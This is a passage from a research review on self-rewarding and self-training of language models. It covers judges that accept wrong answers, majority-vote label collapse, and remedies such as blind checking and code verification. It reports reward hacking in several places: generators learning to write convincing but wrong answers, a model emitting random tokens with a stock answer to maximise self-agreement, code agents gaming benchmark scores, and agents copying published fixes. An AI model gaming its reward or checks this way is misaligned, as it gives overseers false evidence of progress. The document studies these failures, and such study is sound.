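In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful answer in each pair using one randomly drawn principle. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, labelled with the feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

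Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained with human labels for harm. But with too much training, it became overly harsh or answered most hostile prompts with the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues saw this as an example of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), describes a model that seemed to peak around step 250 of reinforcement learning and later began many replies with "I am not designed to".

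When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They judged the results better when they limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference. The limit weakens the influence of each judgment without changing which answer the feedback model prefers.

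*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that grades its own answers instead of relying on a separate judge. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, it wrote four answers to every prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. It then trained on the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Since the same parameters were used for writing and grading, each round also changed the judge.

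| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Score on GSM8K maths problems | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The first two rows are encouraging, and in a small blind test the researchers also preferred the later models. But answers more than doubled in length, which may have biased GPT-4 in their favor. The agreement figures come from a fixed set of human-written answers, so they don't measure how well the judge graded the model's own changing output. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur.

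Later methods change how the model grades itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade individual steps of a solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in maths. Others skip the grading prompt and use the probability the model assigns to its own answer as the reward. Bandyopadhyay (2026) notes in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* that self-evaluation rests on the assumption that judging is easier than generating.

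### Why the judge misses the generator's mistakes

Like a perplexity filter, a judge tends to pass the mistakes it shares with the generator, such as a wrong date or a faulty calculation method. Models from different developers probably share some of these errors too, because they learn from much of the same text.

Judges may also favour their own answers simply because they wrote them, a bias known as self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are better, and a model that finds a question difficult is likely both to answer it wrongly and to grade the answer unreliably. A fair test needs questions with known answers and several judges grading the same mistakes.

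Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K with models from the Qwen3 family. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both generator and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the known solutions only for a separate check of the final answers. To keep accuracy low, Zhou required the generator to answer in a short format with its reasoning mode turned off.

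On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In longer, five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

At the start, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so exactly reproducing the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28% in one round. Instead, the trained model gave about as many wrong answers as before, and they were more convincing. They were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

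When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the judge's reward was the cause, not DPO. However, accuracy rose by only 0.03, so even a perfect filter could do little to improve this generator under these conditions.

Zhou also used judges that had taken no part in the training to grade the same answers. The last row shows a strict ensemble, which accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

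| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Strict ensemble of three | 44% | 55% |

Gemma was more lenient towards Qwen's mistakes than Qwen was, so self-preference can't be the main explanation. The 55% for the ensemble comes from the best of three runs, and the average was 65%. If the three judges' errors had been independent, 24% of wrong answers would have passed before training and 47% after. Shared errors therefore made the ensemble worse, but after training most of the problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. Adding Qwen and Gemma to Llama, the strictest of the three, lowered the false-accept rate by only about two percentage points.

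When the ensemble was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73% on a subset of 128 problems. For a Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble, the share rose from 56% to 85%. The generator had apparently learned to write answers that would convince judges in general.

The effect does not occur in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

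### Committing to an answer first

A judge can often guess whether an answer is right from features that usually go with right answers, such as orderly steps, the relevant quantities and a result of sensible size. Checking the arithmetic takes more work, and Zhou's format left little room for it because the judge's reply was short and gave the scores before the explanation. The judge therefore measures how plausible an answer is, and it gives a high score to a wrong answer that has all these features.

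After training, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-problem subset, even when told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. Seeing the proposed answer seems to influence the judge's own calculation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic et al., 2026) found a similar effect in 192,000 evaluations, where including an earlier score in the judge's context pulled its rating towards that score.

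Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and to accept the generator's answer only if the two matched. The false accept rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, which was roughly one wrong answer accepted in this small subset. The judge could see the generator's answer throughout. The experiment also replaced a score with an exact match, which may account for part of the drop.

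A larger test on all 1,319 problems hid the generator's answer from the judge completely. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. It could now accept a wrong answer only by independently making the same mistake as the generator, so its false-accept rate could not exceed its own error rate on those problems. It solved 93% of all the problems correctly, which puts that limit at about 7% to 9%. The earlier false-accept rate of 71.9% was far above this, which Zhou takes as evidence that the judge had not been solving the problems independently.

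When this blind check served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy still didn't improve.

The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and 20% as a generator, most likely because only the judge could reason through them. A developer with such a judge could train the generator on the judge's answers. In ordinary use the generator would reason too, so the judge would have much less of an advantage.

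### How large can the gap become?

Let a be the generator's accuracy, and let f and g again be the acceptance rates for wrong and right answers. The pass rate is then a·g + (1 − a)·f, and subtracting a gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − g)

Since f can't exceed one, the gap is at most 1 − a. In the main experiment, the final accuracy was 0.202, so the gap could be at most 0.798, and it was 0.736. Zhou calculates this maximum from the accuracy before training, which gives similar results.

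| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The bound holds in every row, as it almost had to, because no pass rate can exceed one. The version based on starting accuracy could fail only if accuracy fell during training. The experiments also show how close the gap between pass rate and true accuracy comes to its ceiling. Without reasoning, the judge ended up accepting almost everything. With reasoning, the gap was about half of its much lower ceiling, and on factual questions the pass rate was below the true accuracy.

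A generator that is already right 84% of the time can fail this way on at most 16% of problems, but those are the problems that further training is supposed to help with.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou tested weaker judges on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge selected one, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its pass rate and the true success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16. The programs it selected worked 29% of the time, compared with 27% without selection.

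When this small judge had to commit to its own solution first, the gap widened to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. The same change helped Qwen3-8B, whose gap fell from 38 points to 23, but using the larger Qwen3-14B brought almost no further improvement. Programs are also harder to compare than numbers, since two correct programs can look different.

Requiring an exact match can still favour errors if the judge is weak. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If a copy of the model solves the problem afresh and accepts only matches, it accepts the right answer 20% of the time and the tempting one 40%. If the judge is always the latest generator, this filter squares the odds between the two answers every round, as selection by self-perplexity does.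 Majority voting among a model's own answers has the same weakness.

### When good and bad answers become too similar

Self-rewarding can also stall because the answers the judge chooses and rejects become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on its own highest-scored (chosen) and lowest-scored (rejected) answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the two sets separately, and the difference between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two sets also became more alike.

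For each pair, DPO changes the model's parameters in proportion to

w × (∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected))

where p is the model's probability for an answer, ∇ log p is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that answer more likely, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the two answers are identical, the terms in brackets cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations. As that distance goes to zero, the gradient vanishes as well, provided that the constant stays bounded.

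The labels probably become less reliable too. If a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and a score difference of 1 shrinks to 1/9, its chance of choosing the better answer falls from 73% to 53%.

In practice, improvement slowed but did not stop. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark judged by a language model, from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over four rounds. Wang and colleagues kept the chosen and rejected answers in each pair further apart by taking rejected answers from the original model when those scored lower. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its answers as the chosen ones when those scored higher. The win rate reached 29.4% after two rounds, using about as much computation as four ordinary rounds.

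The remedy strengthens the signal without making the judge more accurate. It also often rewards the newest model's answers over the original's, much like the preference training that made traits grow in Roe and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues did not test for such traits.

Results from an earlier method got worse in its third round. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced DICE in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. It scores an answer by how much more probable the latest round of training has made it, with a penalty for length. They compared it with a prompted judge like the one Yuan and colleagues used. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting models.

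| Round | DICE, Zephyr | DICE, Llama 3 | Prompted judge, Zephyr | Prompted judge, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 18.2% | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 27.6% | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 20.6% | 14.0% | 16.9% |

Chen and colleagues suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop. Wang and colleagues later used new prompts each round and saw no such reversal in four rounds, which fits this explanation. The two projects also differed in models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

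### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic account. In their model, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Call the most probable answer to a prompt the model's top answer. They prove that after T rounds with n samples each, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

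(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

κ is large when the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers. Its effect on the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts this way can still come to concentrate its probability on fewer answers. More samples per round reduce the rest of the bound.

The proof requires that the model be able to represent the ideal update, and that the top answer have a probability of at least c and lead the runner-up by a margin γ in log-probability. These conditions must hold for every prompt in every round, so they already assume some stability.

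They are also demanding for long answers. If the starting model gives each token of a 100-token top answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 samples and γ and δ set to 1, the first part of the bound is about 2.7. No share can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information here, and smaller values of γ or δ would only raise the bound.

More importantly, the theorem is about the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. If the penalty for moving away from the current model has weight 1, an exact update squares the odds between any two answers each round, as in the example of the tempting mistake. That mistake would become nearly certain, which would count as success under the theorem. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency instead of fitting outside preferences.

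Greater confidence improves accuracy on problems where a model's top answer is already right. The theory therefore supports self-rewarding most strongly for models that are right about most prompts. These are also the models for which Zhou found small gaps.

### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge along with the generator. The same model writes answers, grades them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares pairs of its own gradings. It trains on the preferred answers and the preferred gradings. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge.

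The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 went from 56% to 57%, well within the margin of error. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The paper attributes this to the growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones.

The meta-judge soon developed its own bias toward high scores. It preferred the higher-scoring of two gradings 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for answers from the original, unchanged model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With so many answers near the maximum, the scores became less and less useful for telling good answers from bad. After two rounds, the researchers stopped training the judge and continued training only the generator.

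## Do answer checks protect expert iteration?

In maths and programming, developers can replace the judge with a simpler filter, a program that checks the final answer. They use such checks in expert iteration, a loop in which a model attempts many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that pass, and the next version of the model trains on those. How well the check protects the loop depends mostly on where the reference answer comes from. A textbook answer or a set of tests stays the same as the model changes, but a pseudo-label, usually the answer that most of the model's own attempts agree on, changes with the model.

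### What gets past a known answer

STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and STaR keeps the reasoning only if it ends in the known answer. When the model gets the answer wrong, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. STaR then fine-tunes the original model on all the reasoning it has kept and repeats the cycle. ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2024) drops the hints. It samples many solutions to each problem and keeps those that reach the known answer or pass the tests.

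Both methods reject wrong final answers, so f is zero for those answers and they can't spread, but neither method examines the reasoning. Suppose a question has five options and the model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts. If the other 70% are effectively guesses, a fifth of them will be right, and they will make up 32% of the accepted set. On a hard question, where only 2% of attempts are sound, guesses make up 91%. Open-ended questions greatly reduce this share. If a guess is right one time in a thousand, guesses make up only 5% of the accepted set, even on the hard question.

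Guesses also become rarer from round to round, because they pass less often than sound reasoning. But a faulty method that reliably gives the right answer passes every time, so it persists. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to add up the solutions of √(x + 6) = x. It found the candidates 3 and −2 and added them without checking that both satisfy the equation, which −2 doesn't. Comparing the result with a known answer would catch this mistake. But if the question had asked for the largest solution, the model could have skipped the same check and still answered correctly. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which a model's flawed reasoning led to the right answer. The pass rate doesn't show how common such cases are.

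Programs can also pass their tests without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues that they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026), examined agents that repeatedly revised programs using feedback from running them. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the score that the agents were working towards but brought no gain on the real task. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%. The study did not measure models trained on these programs, so it does not show whether the problem grows over rounds of training.

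Sometimes an agent produces a correct program in the wrong way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but looked up the published fix and copied it. The copied patch passes the tests and may well be correct, but training on it teaches the model to search for fixes instead of working them out. The developers responded by preparing the training environments to prevent leaks, screening them for exploits and auditing the agents' behaviour throughout training.

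Selection by score doesn't always make reward hacking more common. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own harness (the code around the underlying model), and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. On KernelBench tasks, which weren't used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions. The paper doesn't identify which changes were responsible. Because the changes were to the harness, the result may not carry over to a model that trains on its own accepted programs.

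### How majority voting makes a wrong label more certain

Many questions have no known answer, so developers often treat the most common answer among the model's own attempts as correct, as R-Zero does. This often works because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, while correct attempts give the same one.

Majority voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of its attempts, one wrong answer in 45%, and various other wrong answers in the remaining 15%. The table shows how often each of the two leading answers wins the vote, with ties split evenly.

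| Attempts per question | Popular wrong answer wins | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 16 | 59% | 41% |
| 64 | 67% | 33% |
| 256 | 81% | 19% |
| 1,024 | 96% | 4% |

Here the correct answer could win only by chance, and more attempts make that less likely. When the wrong answer wins, the filter accepts every attempt that gives it and rejects every correct one. A generator that exactly reproduced the accepted set would never answer that question correctly again. If training is gentler, and each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor, the average push towards the wrong answer is proportional to the difference between the two columns, which is 5 percentage points with one attempt and 34 with 64.

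If the model gave the correct answer 45% of the time and the popular mistake 40%, the same table would apply in reverse, and 64 attempts would raise the label's accuracy to 67%. Voting therefore tends to raise a model's single-attempt accuracy towards that of its majority answer. The gain can be large, but the model also becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model answers correctly with probability ½ − γ, a majority vote over m attempts is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 attempts and at least 99.4% with 256. Wang and colleagues distinguish this error from sampling error, which shrinks as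 m grows. They conclude that the model's own answers can't generally reveal a wrong majority, because a confident mistake looks just like a confident correct answer.

They trained five models on the unlabelled questions of six benchmarks and tested them on the same questions. Standard majority-vote training improved on the starting model in 23 of the 30 combinations, did worse in four, and collapsed in three. Qwen2.5-7B improved on all six benchmarks, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version's accuracy on a set of maths questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

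### The collapse on DAPO

A model can also learn to agree with itself without solving anything. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* when they used majority voting as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 16 problems 32 times each, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers. They tested both models on American maths competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) that were not in the training data.

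On two of the three training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, the self-rewarded model's best accuracy matched that of the model trained on true answers. On all three sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. Few filters perform this well without labels.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. The self-rewarded model at first improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of that model's final accuracy. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept slowly improving. During the collapse, both the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The model had begun to write a string of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes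 through the data.

This behaviour earns the maximum reward, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the question produces answers that always agree. The 400 to 600 steps before the peak covered only 6,400 to 9,600 problems, about half of the set, so the collapse did not require training repeatedly on the same wrong labels.

A calculation suggests why it was so sudden, and why it came sooner on hard problems. A stock answer gets no reward until it wins a vote. If 80% of the model's genuine attempts at an easy problem agree, the stock answer must make up more than 44% of all attempts to win. On a hard problem, where only 10% of genuine attempts give the most common genuine answer, the stock answer needs just over 9%. It can therefore start winning on the hardest problems, become more common, and then win on easier ones.

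Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stopping early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and true answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, were enough to find it.
- Taking all the labels from the starting model before training. A stock answer that appears later can't change these labels. Training was much more stable, with performance comparable to that of self-rewarded training.
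- Training only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on all of DAPO. Selecting problems by how strongly the model's attempts agreed worked for this, so the method needs no labels.

They also trained the model directly on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. The model settled on one answer per question, after which every attempt earned the same reward and gave it no signal to learn from. They suggest that small question sets are safer for this reason, but Wang and colleagues' results show that a small set isn't enough to prevent collapse. When they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, almost all the labels were wrong from the start. The model's agreement with itself rose towards 100%, while its accuracy, which started at only 0.8%,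 fell to zero. Anyone who tracked only agreement would have seen steady progress.

Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it also collapsed on AIME 2025 with this model. Making smaller updates on close votes can't help when a wrong answer wins by a wide margin.

### Label accuracy in later rounds

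When the model also writes the questions, its labels can get worse even as its scores improve. In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write 1,000 problems per round and attempt each one 16 times. They kept the problems on which its attempts disagreed moderately. To label a problem, they took the two most common answers and, for each, told the model that the answer was wrong and had it solve the problem again. If both new solutions gave the same answer, they used it as the label. Otherwise, they dropped the problem.

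The table compares the accuracy of these labels with that of majority voting, using answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, as the reference.

| Round | Majority voting | AERO's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 43% | 61% |
| 5 | 35% | 51% |

By round five, about two thirds of the majority-vote labels were wrong. AERO's check was more accurate but still wrong about half the time, and part of its advantage may come from dropping problems where it gave no clear answer. Like the judge that commits to its own answer first, AERO's check makes the model solve the problem again, but the model has the same parameters and probably many of the same misconceptions.

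The problems became harder every round, so these figures combine the effects of training and harder problems. Even without any training, the same model would have labelled the later problems less accurately. DeepSeek-R1 probably makes more mistakes on the harder problems too. The model still improved with poor labels. When Gao and colleagues replaced their own check with majority voting, the model's best average over nine benchmarks was 46.9, compared with 45.7 before training and 48.5 with the full method.

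Wei and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using reference answers that people had verified. When Qwen3-8B trained on its own questions with majority labels, the accuracy of those labels fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five. The questions changed here too, but a second version of the model, trained with two additions, labelled the same round-five questions with 75% accuracy. At least those ten points must be due to how the models were trained rather than to the difficulty of the questions, although they amount to only 20 questions out of 200.

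One addition was a memory of past errors, which a separate model compiled to guide the choice of new questions. It accounted for seven of the ten points. The other was a rule that the leading answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. Such a rule would usually discard a question with a 45% to 40% split, given enough attempts, but it would accept one where the wrong answer leads by 60% to 30%. Even with both additions, the model's average on maths benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in round five and fell to 71.4% by round seven.

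### Building labels from smaller problems

A model can avoid voting on a hard problem by splitting it into easier ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models on tasks where the researchers could control every source of error. To label a large maze, for example, they joined the model's routes through smaller rooms. The model then trained on these labels and moved on to larger mazes. It learned to solve mazes well beyond its starting range, whereas labelling the large mazes directly brought little or no improvement.

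The accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of their parts. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that started at 79.9% reached 19.4%. If errors in different rooms are independent, the stronger starting model would get a 13-room route entirely right 92% of the time and the weaker one 5% of the time, so the gap between them is much larger in the labels than on single rooms.

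Combining correct partial sums can also give a wrong answer. To add 1160 and 2245, the method adds the two-digit blocks separately (11 + 22 and 60 + 45), then joins the results to get 33105 instead of 3405. Without a filter, accuracy rose at first and then declined. A filter that rejected sums with a carry between the blocks restored the improvement. It needed no answer key because the mistake follows from the method and is easy to recognise. The model still learned to solve the kind of sum that the filter had removed.

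On a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the filter ensured that joining the parts added no errors. But it removed joined strings whose longest run crossed the boundary between parts, so no label contained a run longer than those in the parts. Accuracy on boundary-crossing runs fell close to zero once they were three symbols longer than any run in either part. Overall accuracy stayed high because such strings were a minority.

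### Why EasyRL's labels improved

With EasyRL, a method from Yu and colleagues, pseudo-labels across the unlabelled maths problems became steadily more accurate over three rounds in both Qwen models for which they tracked accuracy. They gave the model true answers to 2,000 of the easier problems in a set of 20,000. After training on these, the model labelled the other 18,000, which were all harder. EasyRL accepted a label if repeated attempts agreed, had the model reconsider less certain cases, and left the most uncertain ones for a later round.

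EasyRL differs from self-play loops, in which the model writes its own questions, in at least three ways:

| | AERO and plain self-play | EasyRL |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | None | 2,000 easy problems, in every round |
| Questions | New ones each round, usually harder | A fixed set |
| Uncertain cases | Sought out for training, within limits | Left for later rounds |

The fixed set of problems probably explains much of the difference in the figures. A model that gets better at maths will label the same problems more accurately, whereas in AERO any improvement has to keep pace with harder questions. The true answers also penalise a stock answer in every round, because it would be wrong on nearly all 2,000 labelled problems. No experiment varied these features one at a time while tracking label accuracy, but Yu and colleagues did test their effect on benchmark scores. Removing the initial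 training on true answers lowered the average score by 2.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the 7-billion one, while removing the selection of labels by certainty lowered it by 5.3 and 3.9.

The benchmark results are encouraging but noisy. The larger model's average over five maths benchmarks rose from 38.5 to 45.3, 46.6 and then 50.6 over the three rounds. That is slightly higher than the 49.5 scored by a model trained on true answers to all 20,000 problems. Most of the last round's gain came from four more correct answers on AIME 2024 and two more on AMC. Three rounds may be too few for a collapse to appear, although AERO's majority labels had already lost 25 points by then.

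### Giving verified answers more votes

A developer without true answers can still bring in outside evidence by running code. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each attempt's calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matched the attempt's answer, that attempt counted as several votes, typically five.

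In the example with a popular mistake, suppose the check confirms half of the correct attempts and a fifth of those with the popular wrong answer. Out of 100 attempts, the correct answer gets 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 votes, and the popular wrong one gets 9 × 5 + 36 = 81. The correct answer now wins, and would win as long as the check confirmed less than about 42% of the attempts with the popular wrong answer.

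Weighted voting beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Most other gains were four points or less, often within the variation between runs, but gains in all 15 combinations are unlikely to be luck. With a checking model that couldn't run code, the AIME score was 18.3%, so running code accounted for about half of the improvement there. When the generator itself used the code tool to solve problems, performance got worse. Liao and colleagues attribute this to coding errors mixing with reasoning errors.

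The checking model's verdicts were right only 73% to 75% of the time, and it confirmed only 41% to 59% of the correct attempts. On a benchmark where the generator is right 20% of the time, a checker that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time. The checking model's errors help explain why discarding all unconfirmed attempts worked less well than giving confirmed ones more votes. A checker with half a billion parameters produced less stable labels than plain voting.

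Running code also can't correct a misread question. If the program only repeats an attempt's own calculations, it catches arithmetic errors but confirms a wrong approach carried out correctly. The check worked much better on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For these, the checker wrote the puzzle's statements as logical constraints and passed them to a solver, which tested the answer against the question itself. The starting model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Training with plain majority voting lowered this to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

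## Does retraining the filter along with the generator help?

Retraining a filter helps mainly when the new labels contain information that the old filter lacked. Most filters are learned models, which become outdated if they stay frozen while the generator's outputs drift, unlike a check that runs code, which gives the same verdict however the generator changes. Developers can retrain a learned filter on current outputs, but they need labels for those outputs first. If the labels come from the generator or the filter itself, the retrained filter can inherit the errors it is supposed to catch.

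A filter trained on its own labels becomes more confident but little more accurate. If it gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right, it will label that answer as right, and training on the label will push its estimate towards 100%.

Retraining the verifier on the generator's outputs can leave the generator further from the truth than keeping the verifier frozen. In the regression model of Yi and colleagues, the generator's estimate converges to a frozen verifier's centre. Suppose instead that the verifier is refitted each round, with the truth at 0, the centre starting at 0.3 and the estimate starting at 1.0. In each round, the estimate moves 30% of the way to the centre, and then refitting moves the centre halfway to the new estimate. They converge to 0.68, whereas with a frozen verifier the estimate would converge to 0.3. If the estimate starts at −0.5, they converge to −0.13, which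 is closer to the truth than 0.3, but only by luck, because the truth has no influence on where they meet. If outside labels moved the centre halfway to the truth each round instead, the estimate would converge to the truth from any starting point.

### An image generator that grades its own pictures

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (October 2026) measured both sides of this dilemma in image generators. Its figures may not carry over to text, although the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and colleagues, like these generators, use the same parameters to produce and grade their output.

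The main model, Scale-RAE, combines a language model with a network that generates images. The language model can read an image's internal representation, before Scale-RAE turns it into pixels, and answer whether the image matches the prompt. The researchers ran 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 12 images per prompt, using the strength of the language model's "Yes" as the reward.

The experiment varied the judge and the reward. The judge used either a frozen copy of the original weights or the generator's current weights, which changed during training. The reward was either the prompt-matching score or a control that measured how well the model could remove noise added to an image. All four combinations trained the same parts of the generator, with five runs each. The reward could not adjust the judge directly, so a judge with shared weights changed only as a side effect of training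 the generator.

The table shows the change in score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts. The original model scored 49.5 out of 100.

| Reward | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety of images (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt matching | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Prompt matching | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

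Freezing the judge prevented only 1.8 of the 9.4 points of damage. The rest came from the generator producing images that the fixed judge overrated. The control runs lost far more variety and their scores barely changed, so a loss of variety can't explain the decline.

The bad images looked fine but did not match their prompts. In one, a cat that should have faced a window looked at the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van. A likelihood filter would have accepted typical outputs, because each prompt-matching group's average improbability score under the original model stayed below the 95th percentile for that model's own samples. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, three raters judged the original model's image more faithful to the prompt 68% of the time against the frozen-judge version and 74% against the shared one, excluding ties. They had no clear preference on visual quality.

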